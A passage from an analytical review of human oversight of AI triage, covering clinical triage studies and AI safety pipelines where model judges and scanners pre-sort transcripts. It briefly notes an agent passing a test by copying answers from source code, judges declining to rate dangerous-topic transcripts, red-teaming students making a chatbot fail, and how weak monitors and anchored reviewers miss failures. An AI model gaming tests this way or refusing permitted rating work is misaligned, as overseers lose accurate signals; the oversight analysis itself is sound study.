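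Karraz and Shahin propose this effect but haven't measured it. The students missed more cancers when the screen showed "absent", which also suggests that silence may be less of a problem than an explicit negative. The argument about records is easier to answer in AI pre-triage, because a "low" label is itself an output. A company that stores it beside the reviewer's decision can later find the cases where both were wrong.

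How the reviewer's task is defined also changes what counts as a hit. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors in AI output, including unfairness as well as inaccuracy. They apply signal detection theory, treating a faulty output as the signal and the threshold as how much evidence a person needs before reporting one. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score the detection of unfair outputs, so the reference-standard problem arises here too.

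A hit can mean detecting a severe case or detecting a faulty label. These are the same for transcripts labelled "low" but opposites for those labelled "high", where the label is faulty when the transcript is harmless. A reviewer who is reluctant to contradict the model will therefore need a lot of evidence to call a "low" transcript severe and very little to call a "high" one severe. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a third definition, in which a hit means accepting correct advice that the person had initially disagreed with. Thresholds from papers that define a hit differently can't be compared directly.

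*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of effective oversight: detecting errors, taking over when the system fails, and working with the system so that the two together outperform either alone. The standard for all three is whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a company whose accuracy rose from 84% to 93% would still have to find out what harm, if any, the 15 extra misses caused.

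### When the AI misses a severe case

Researchers have studied how an AI's misses mislead people since at least 2004, when Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues published *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty British film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms using a program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the sets so that 30 contained a cancer and the program failed to mark 20 of those cancers correctly. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers on average.

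That was so low that the researchers suspected the cases might simply be hard. They gave the same films to 19 other readers without the program, and those readers caught significantly more cancers. The difference was greatest for cancers that the program had missed. The researchers couldn't randomise the readers, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But the group with the program had 12 radiologists, compared with six in the other group, so a shortage of qualified readers is unlikely to explain why it caught fewer cancers.

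The readers who used the program knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had missed roughly 30% of cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and Alberdi and colleagues deliberately made this set resemble the old ones so that readers wouldn't notice the change. The readers may have trusted the program as much as its earlier performance warranted. A company could unintentionally put its reviewers in the same position if it replaces its labelling model or its agents start to misbehave in new ways.

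Recent studies use more capable systems, and their results are more mixed. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help raised readers' overall discrimination from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a scale where 50% is chance. But readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms, so the study gives no sign that misses mislead people more easily than false alarms do. The 70% doesn't measure how many abnormalities the AI caused readers to miss, because they might have overlooked some of them anyway.

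The choice of cases can also easily distort comparisons between the two kinds of error. On the clear knee X-rays in the experiment by Baltay and colleagues, students over-relied on the classifier only by accepting its failures to detect arthritis. But the classifier had raised no false alarms on those images for them to accept. When the researchers counted the doubtful images as healthy, 247 of 354 instances of over-reliance were accepted false alarms.

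In two studies, readers appear to resist a wrong AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. This shows that radiologists can overrule a miss, but the count excludes cases in which most of them agreed with the AI's miss, so it doesn't measure how often the AI misled them.

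The other study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, looked at breast screening in which a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Second readers may defer less to software than to a colleague. However, the AI was about as sensitive as the human first readers and raised more false alarms, so the result may mostly reflect second readers' willingness to dismiss false alarms. Final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%.

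Wrong AI estimates affected less experienced residents much more than advanced ones in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents, ten early-stage and ten advanced, read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. In malignant cases, the early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so 88% of the time with a right estimate and 96% with a wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance.

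Each of these percentages comes from only about 25 answers, and the residents read descriptions instead of looking at images. No group worked without an AI estimate, so the fall from 92% to 48% combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Still, the result contrasts with Benk and Miller's claim that expertise gives no protection. Both can be true if training mainly improves discrimination, because people who discriminate better have less reason to shift their threshold when a label appears.

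Under the ln(3)/d′ rule, a label shifts the threshold more for reviewers with a lower d′. If two reviewers start at c = 0 and respond ideally to a "low" label that divides the odds of severity by three, one with a d′ of 3 would go from catching 93% of severe transcripts to catching 87% of those labelled "low", while one with a d′ of 1 would go from 69% to 27%. The weaker reviewer is right to rely on the label, because they can barely tell the transcripts apart, but they provide very little protection against its mistakes.

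Patterson and Kunar discuss a proposal to have experienced readers check the scans a system marks as positive and less experienced staff check the negative ones. They advise against it for cancer screening, because less experienced readers may depend more on the system and miss the cancers it didn't flag. A safety team may be tempted to assign staff the same way, because items labeled low severity look routine, but then the serious cases the model missed would go to the reviewers least able to catch them.

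## What happened when triage staff were given AI recommendations

The threshold experiments mostly used stored images or word puzzles, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Some hospitals and ambulance services have given AI recommendations to staff handling real patients, and their results show more directly whether people with a model catch more of the severe cases than people without one.

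A nurse can be wrong to follow a recommendation or to override it, depending on whether the recommendation was right. Hospitals usually record only how often staff agree with a tool, which doesn't show how often they rely on it. Suppose a nurse would have chosen the tool's level for 80 of 100 patients anyway. For the other 20, she switches to the tool's level 15 times and overrides it 5 times. The hospital would record 95% agreement, but the tool changed only 15 decisions, and those changes helped only if it was right about those patients more often than she was.

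The figure of 80 is realistic. AHRQ's *HopScore*, a US government summary of a Johns Hopkins project, reports 80% concordance between a triage tool and nurses using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).

### Three emergency departments at Yale

The best evidence that AI pre-triage helps comes from a study of a successor to that tool. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System before and after each adopted the tool. There were 83,404 visits in the 180 days before adoption and 91,244 in the 180 days after.

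*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends a triage level from 1 to 5. The nurse enters what she would normally collect, such as the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs, and the tool adds active medical problems from the patient's record. It then estimates the patient's risk of critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and ordinary admission. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation in plain language, and she can choose another.

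| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Identified among those needing critical care | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 min | 292 min |

Of every 100 patients who needed critical care, nurses missed about 21 before they had the tool and 17 afterwards. They also put a smaller share of all patients in the top two levels, so the improvement didn't come from overtriaging more people. Their initial detection rate of 79% isn't comparable with the 66% that Sax and colleagues found in California, because that study counted life-stabilising treatments instead of intensive care and death.

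Nurses did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery. The 28-year-old with the suspected ruptured pregnancy could well need it, so a tool that helps with critical illness on average might not help her.

The largest change was the move to levels 4 and 5, which sent many more patients to the quicker stream for minor cases. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, chest pain became more common among patients in these levels. That may be an improvement, since most chest pain isn't a heart attack, but it also makes it more important that the tool correctly identifies which chest pains are harmless. Taylor and colleagues did not test whether patients ended up healthier.

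### How much of the change came from the tool

The study had no comparison group of departments without the tool, so other changes over the same months could have contributed to the result. The 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after also fell in different seasons, with different illnesses. The three departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single outside event is less likely to explain the result at all of them.

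Some of the reported gains are too large for the label alone to explain. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that high-acuity patients went on to critical care more than two hours sooner. But in California, undertriage delayed care by only eight minutes on average, and at Yale, only about four more in every 100 critically ill patients were identified. Moving minor cases out of the main treatment area could have sped up care for the remaining patients, but so could anything that freed beds on the wards. The 19-minute reduction in overall stay is more believable, because Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 minutes of it to the tool after adjusting for other differences between the two periods.

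Levin and colleagues also credit the tool with making room for 9.6% more visits. If each patient's stay is 5% shorter, a department can treat about 5% more patients in the same number of hours, so roughly half of that increase needs another explanation. Their estimate of the financial benefit depends on this attribution and on how they count costs. It is $12.6 million by one method and $0.9 million by another.

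The earlier Johns Hopkins project had a similar before-and-after design but different results. Patients there saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner and staff decided on admission 58 minutes sooner, but AHRQ reports no change in the time from arrival to discharge.

Contamination could also have made the tool look better than it was, because a level 2 label may make physicians more willing to use intensive care. Deaths are less likely to be affected in this way, but the measure combines deaths with intensive care use.

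Several of the people who evaluated the tool stand to gain from it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) says that Scott Levin co-founded the company that sold it, that the emergency physician Jeremiah Hinson was the company's chief medical officer, and that Beckman Coulter later bought the company. Hinson also co-wrote the Yale study. He and Levin are entitled to royalties and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, Beckman Coulter's parent company. Taylor has reported research funding from Beckman Coulter. These interests are a good reason to want a randomised trial by people without a stake in the result, though they don't make the figures wrong.

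### Nurses who agreed with the tool did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement generally identified severe outcomes better than the tool did alone, while nurses with low agreement always did worse than the tool. This doesn't necessarily mean that the low-agreement nurses should have followed the tool's recommendations more often.

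Nurses whose ratings matched the tool's more often would tend to be more accurate even if every nurse ignored it. A skilled nurse and a good tool will often agree because both usually reach the right triage level, while a nurse who makes many mistakes will disagree with the tool more often. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may simply have had better clinical judgement. The more useful finding is that these nurses outperformed the tool, which they could only have done by correctly overriding it in some cases.

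The tool's workflow doesn't capture what each nurse would have chosen alone, which would settle much of this. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Hinson told Brooks that the nurse enters the patient's details and advances the screen, sees the recommended level with its main reasons, and then agrees or enters a different number. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes the same order. Because the nurse sees the recommendation before choosing a level, the records can't separate the 80 patients in the earlier example from the 15.

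Hinson also told Brooks that most hospitals using the tool let nurses change its recommendation by only one level. This guards against careless overrides but also prevents nurses from fully correcting larger errors. If the tool recommends level 4 for a patient who belongs at level 2, the nurse can only raise the patient to level 3.

The Yale tool is a conventional statistical model, so its results may not carry over to language models. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and found that generative AI tends to overtriage. It also found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer explanations in plain language, like those the Yale tool provides.

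### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial called MASAI avoids the main weakness of the Yale study by randomly assigning women to one of two ways of reading mammograms in the same period. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

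The radiologists could see the score for every examination and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas. The software therefore influenced both how many radiologists read each examination and what they expected to find.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

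| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading work fell by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less clear. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

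There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard-reading group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). This is weaker evidence than the university's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases" implies. The trial was designed to test only whether AI-supported reading would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. It narrowly met this criterion, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 18% more.

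The first two rows of the table show that the higher sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data on deaths over a longer period would be stronger evidence.

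MASAI can't show which part of the system helped. The marks may have pointed radiologists to cancers they would have overlooked, or the second reader may have caught more because the software had picked out the riskiest examinations. A low score may also have made the single reader less careful, but any cancers missed as a result were fewer than the extra cancers found elsewhere.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

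When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and explain how to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyses the call audio and updates the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

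The model seemed likely to help because it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across 169,049 calls, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues randomised the calls that set off an alert, showing dispatchers the alert in one group but not the other. They analysed 654 calls that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
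| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and should have received more training. This partly explains the results, but the trial's design also gave the alerts little opportunity to help.

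The comparison of 85.0% with 77.5% covers all cardiac arrests, whereas the trial included only those the model had detected. Dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of these, so they were evidently easier to recognise than the average arrest. Even full compliance with the alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10. Their results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, and a gain of 7 would have been most of the possible improvement.

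The paper also says that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had heeded the model. But 32 of those arrests were in the group that didn't see alerts, so those dispatchers had no alerts to ignore. The other 22 were in the group that did, so the evidence of ignored alerts in real arrests is 22 cases out of 318, or 7%.

Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, since 2,122 of the 2,581 (82%) in the group that saw them were false. An alert that is right about one time in five still justifies asking again whether the patient is breathing, but the protocol required dispatchers who heeded one to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately. Their only other option was to ignore it. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest they recognised.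 The chance to save a life may justify that many extra ambulances, but a dispatcher can't easily judge this in the middle of a call.

The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after it appeared, while those whose alerts were hidden took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. Most dispatchers seem to have kept asking questions until they were convinced.

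The trial's system hid about half of the alerts, so a dispatcher who saw none couldn't tell whether the model had produced no alert or the system had hidden one. The absence of an alert was therefore less reassuring than it would be in ordinary use. Because of this accidental safeguard, the trial provides little evidence about the harm that false reassurance might do.

### What the person adds to the model

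A person reviewing a model's output helps only if they sometimes notice what it missed. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Triage nurses predicted whether the patient would be admitted in 46,912 visits. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a model and 86.2% for a combined vote of the two.

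This result may understate what human review can add, because the model's inputs already included the nurse's triage level and the text of her notes. Much of what she knew had reached the model before she voted. The yes-or-no question also didn't record how confident she was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than an objective score overall but better when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. A vote that counted only confident nurses might have done better.

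Accuracy is a poor measure here as well. The published figures imply that hospitals admitted about 20% of these patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been about 80% accurate. Nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted, and the model identified 70.8% when set to predict admission at a probability of 30% or higher.

Admission is also different from severity. Only 64.8% of level 1 patients were admitted. Someone with anaphylaxis can need treatment within minutes and go home the same day, while a frail patient in no immediate danger may need to be admitted. The model could therefore help a hospital plan its beds even if it didn't help staff decide whom to see first. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a benefit that the study didn't test, because the nurses never worked with the model's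 predictions.

The Canadian study of nurses overriding software is more encouraging about human review. Although those nurses mostly raised levels, Physician's Weekly reports that they didn't fill the top ones with patients who didn't need to be there. Among the visits whose levels the nurses changed, deaths, intensive-care consultations and admissions were at least as common in the nurses' top two levels as in the software's. But the nurses left 91.5% of the software's levels unchanged, and the study can't show how many of those they had checked rather than simply accepted.

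### The Turkish trial of 18,000 patients

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports the most dramatic results. Nurses at an Istanbul hospital triaged 6,000 patients with an AI tool, 6,000 with the ESI and 6,000 with the Manchester scale. Compared with the Manchester scale, the AI tool was associated with 61% lower odds of death in the department and an average wait of 15 minutes instead of 35. If these results were reliable, they would be the strongest evidence of benefit from any of these studies.

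The paper's description of its methods doesn't support that much confidence. It calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others. The study excluded anyone who came to the department more than once while it ran, which nobody could have known when a nurse first triaged the patient with one of the three systems. It also excluded patients who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, for whom triage matters most. Its definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the emergency department.

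The results have problems too. Two physicians reviewed 300 records from each group for triage errors, but the table of errors gives counts out of 6,000. In the patient survey, every score was between 8 and 10 for the AI tool, between 7 and 9 for the ESI, and between 6 and 8 for the Manchester scale. Thousands of real patients would probably disagree more than that. The ethics committee's approval is dated seven months after the last patient's visit. The study shouldn't count as evidence for or against AI triage until someone can examine the original data.

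### When a recommendation changes the outcome

MASAI and the Copenhagen trial differ most clearly in what happened after the model flagged a case. In MASAI, a mammogram with a score of 10 went to a second radiologist whether or not the first found the score convincing. In Copenhagen, an alert had an effect only if a busy dispatcher changed their mind mid-call. The heart-tracing protocol in California also suggests that a model can help more reliably if its output automatically triggers a modest extra check. But no trial has varied this feature alone, and reading mammograms differs from answering emergency calls in many other ways.

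The benefit of a model also depends on how many severe cases staff miss without it. Nurses at Yale had been missing 21% of the patients who needed critical care, while dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing less than 10% of the cardiac arrests that the model could have flagged. A model with higher sensitivity than its users will still add little if it mostly detects cases they would catch anyway. Before buying a model, a hospital or company should count the severe cases that the model finds and staff miss, because comparing overall sensitivities doesn't give that number.

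Staff also need a response proportionate to how often the model is right. A second reading takes a radiologist's time, whereas a false alarm in Copenhagen could send an ambulance and a physician to someone whose heart was beating normally.

Staff can also err by following the model too closely. The fetal ultrasound readers accepted most of the AI's misses, which may reflect automation bias. The Copenhagen dispatchers, by contrast, left 22 real arrests unrecognised despite a correct alert. Training people to trust the model more would reduce failures to act on correct alerts, but would probably also lead them to accept more of the model's mistakes. The live triage studies do not estimate how often nurses followed a wrong recommendation they would otherwise have avoided, because the nurses did not record their own triage level before seeing the tool's.

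Every patient and mammogram in these studies got some human attention, whatever the model recommended. A level 5 patient at Yale still saw a nurse, and a mammogram with a score of 1 still went to a radiologist. Neither result is evidence that a company can safely let a model decide which transcripts go unread.

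## AI safety signals sorted by models before people see them

AI companies already use models to do the first review of records that may need a safety response. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), OpenAI, for example, sends human reviewers ChatGPT conversations in which users express an intent to harm others. The reviewers can refer a user to the police if they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

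Transcripts of safety tests go through a similar process. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model invents a scenario and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on measures such as how concerning the behaviour was. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that developers and outside evaluators increasingly rely on such tools before a model is released. Models can also rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, so engineers know which to fix first.

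Models sort safety signals first mainly because there is too much material for people to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that an agent can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (fragments of words) on a single test task, far more than anyone could read. They had two models scan transcripts for flaws in the tests and rate the severity of those flaws from 0 to 3. The models found problems that reviewers would have struggled to find alone. In one test, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it copied them from the graph's source code.

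The scanners' sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading. A flaw that reviewers overlooked because no scanner had flagged it would not count as a miss. For ambiguous answer formats, one scanner's sensitivity was 25% after Mohl and colleagues corrected for reviewers having read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others. Without that correction it would have been 70%, since the scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts that reviewers confirmed.

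### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages suggested possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, The Wall Street Journal reports. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, an attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the account's user, an 18-year-old who also died, as the suspect.

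OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if a user posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It had flagged a mass shooting suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities" but found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The company also says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. It contacted the police after learning of the attack.

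Employees noticed the signal and escalated it to leaders who had the authority to act, but the company never reported it to the police. There is no sign that the model's label misled anyone, since it flagged the account for violent activity and some employees took the flag seriously enough to argue for calling the police. A more sensitive model would not have changed the outcome, because this one had already found the account.

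The disagreement seems to have been mostly about the evidence threshold. Requiring a danger to be both credible and imminent sets the threshold high, which is defensible if many people write about violence and very few commit it. If one in 1,000 users who wrote such messages went on to attack someone, a company that reported them all would send police to 999 others for each attacker. The real proportion could be very different, and this case isn't enough to estimate it, because the public knows about these messages as a result of what happened later, while equally alarming messages that led to nothing stay private.

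A referral also might not have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But that history is also an argument for a lower referral threshold, because the police already knew about the guns and could have considered them alongside the messages if OpenAI had shared them. A company that judges a threat only from its own records will sometimes underestimate it.

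On 26 February 2026, OpenAI said its recent policy changes would have led it to pass the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). It also promised further steps in response to the Canadian government's concerns. That is an easy test, because any sufficiently low threshold would catch the case that prompted the changes. To judge the new policy, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI now refers to the police and how many of them the police consider dangerous.

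### Signals that get no label

The Tumbler Ridge account was at least flagged. Sometimes a model returns no label, and the company then needs a rule for handling the signal.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had two judges, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rate the testing model's behavior in 893 Petri transcripts, for example how openly harmful its requests were. The ratings did not measure how severe the tested model's conduct was. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of the transcripts (14%), most of them about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. When only one judge gave a score, the researchers used that score, and they dropped transcripts with none.

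They therefore dropped at most nine transcripts. With Opus 5 as the only judge, they would have lost all 126, so a second judge is a useful and inexpensive precaution. It doesn't solve the whole problem, because judges can have different standards. On a measure of whether the tested model ignored its operator's rules, Opus 5 scored no transcript in one group above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 of them 5 or higher. When Opus 5 declines, the remaining score may come from a stricter or more lenient judge, and Opus 5 will decline most often on the most dangerous subjects.

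When a safety queue drops unrated transcripts, nobody reads them. Dropping them is often reasonable in research, though. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared testing methods, they kept the comparison fair by dropping a scenario from every method if a judge had refused to rate it under one.

Counting a missing label as harmless has the same effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a judge to check 6,920 responses for an expected unsafe answer. About 5% of the labels (roughly 350) were empty, and the analysis counted them as "false", as if the unsafe answer were absent. Long records may be especially likely to go unrated. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), missing scores were concentrated in particular judges and measures and, for one judge, in longer prompts.

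In the earlier example of 100,000 monthly signals, 20 of them severe, suppose the model declines to label 1% of the harmless signals and 40% of the severe ones. It then labels 12 severe signals and flags 90% of those, or about 11. If the company puts unlabelled signals in the low pile, the model's real sensitivity is 54%, but a test that uses only labelled signals would give 90%.

If reviewers read the unlabelled signals instead, they will find eight severe ones among about 1,008, or one in 126, which is close to the one in 112 among flagged signals. The 40% is invented, though, and Opus 5's refusals seem to have depended on the subject. A subject can be dangerous even when the transcript needs no escalation, as when a model correctly refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A company should check how often its own model's refusals coincide with severe cases before deciding how urgently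 to read the unlabelled signals.

### What 96% agreement means

Researchers often defend a model's labels by showing that people agree with them, for example 96% of the time. If those people saw the model's label before making their own judgment, some of that agreement could be anchoring.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure the difference. It tests AI agents on simulated working days with colleagues played by other models, and a judge decides whether each agent passed a list of checks. Human reviewers made their own rulings before seeing the judge's, again after seeing them, and once more after discussing the case.

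| Stage | Reviewer agreed with judge | Rulings that both reviewers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the judge's ruling | 93.1% | 20 |
| After seeing it | 96.3% | 6 |
| After discussion | 97.2% | 20 |

Showing reviewers the judge's ruling cut disagreement by nearly half. Some of that may have been an improvement, since a ruling can help a reviewer notice something they overlooked. But the number of rulings both reviewers rejected fell from 20 to 6, then returned to 20 after they talked, though not necessarily the same 20. This suggests that some of the extra agreement was deference to the judge.

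However, agreement can be high even when reviewers don't see the verdict. In *VADE* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in finance and law agreed with 96.7% of the judge's rulings without seeing any of them.

A more serious problem is that easy passes dominate all these percentages. In *CoworkerBench*, blind reviewers gave 234 failing answers on checks the main judge had ruled on, and the judge had passed the check in 29.5% of those cases, although overall agreement was 92.9%. Similarly, the judge in *VADE* caught only 38 of the 51 items that reviewers failed, or 75%. A safety team cares most about these failures, so it should ask what share of them the judge caught before asking about overall agreement. Some of the apparent misses may be the reviewers' errors, since two blind reviewers in *CoworkerBench* disagreed with each other on about one check in ten.

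In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), 75 of 81 human labels were "no" on whether an agent had really verified its work. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with 93% of the labels. The actual detector's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29.

*Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of agent safety, shows that human review can be a weak check when reviewers see the verdict first. Two master's students received each case with the judge's verdict, which they either confirmed or corrected. They corrected fewer than 5% of the verdicts. That low rate could mean that the judge was accurate or that the students confirmed its verdicts without reading the cases carefully.

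A judge's consistency isn't good evidence of accuracy either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge that graded 2,160 agent episodes twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%, and nearly all the mismatches were episodes that the judge passed but the benchmark marked as failures. The paper doesn't determine which was right.

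Anthropic's 2026 comparison of a model's severity ratings for software vulnerabilities with those of experts raises the same questions. If the experts read the model's rating before giving their own, their agreement partly measures how persuasive the rating was. If they worked from the model's report, they may also have missed whatever it left out. If they reviewed mainly the vulnerabilities the model rated severe, their agreement is weak evidence about the ones it rated low. Unlike with most safety signals, experts can often test a vulnerability by trying to exploit it, which provides a better reference standard than a second opinion.

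Blind checking helps, but researchers still have to decide who was right when people and the judge disagree. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person who couldn't see the verdicts agreed with one judge on seven of ten transcripts, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the person misreading the instructions. That may be correct, but if researchers always resolve disagreements in the judge's favour, human checks can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

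Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe an error that people would have been unlikely to catch by looking at verdicts. They were testing whether one set of brain connections differed more between patients and healthy people than another set did, using a platform that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. Because of a software fault, a backup agent counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the effect went the wrong way. Almost all comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis, and the automated review did not flag the error. A human reviewer found it by reading the code and the results. After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

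### Seventy-one auditors with and without AI help

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to human review of model-labelled safety signals. They asked 71 students at an American university to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, in varying order. One agent suggested prompts. When a conversation ended, a second named any failure it found and gave it a risk level, and a third drafted a report.

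| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful prompts | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Turns rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The agents helped students find more failures overall. Thirty students did better with them, six did worse and 35 had no success either way. The prompts students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when they had AI help, at 12.9% compared with 4.4% without it. Students may have learned from the suggestions, although some said they had started to copy the suggestions' style.

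The second agent flagged 275 of the 310 turns. When students judged these turns, they entered the same type of failure as the agent for 264 (96%) and the same severity for 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

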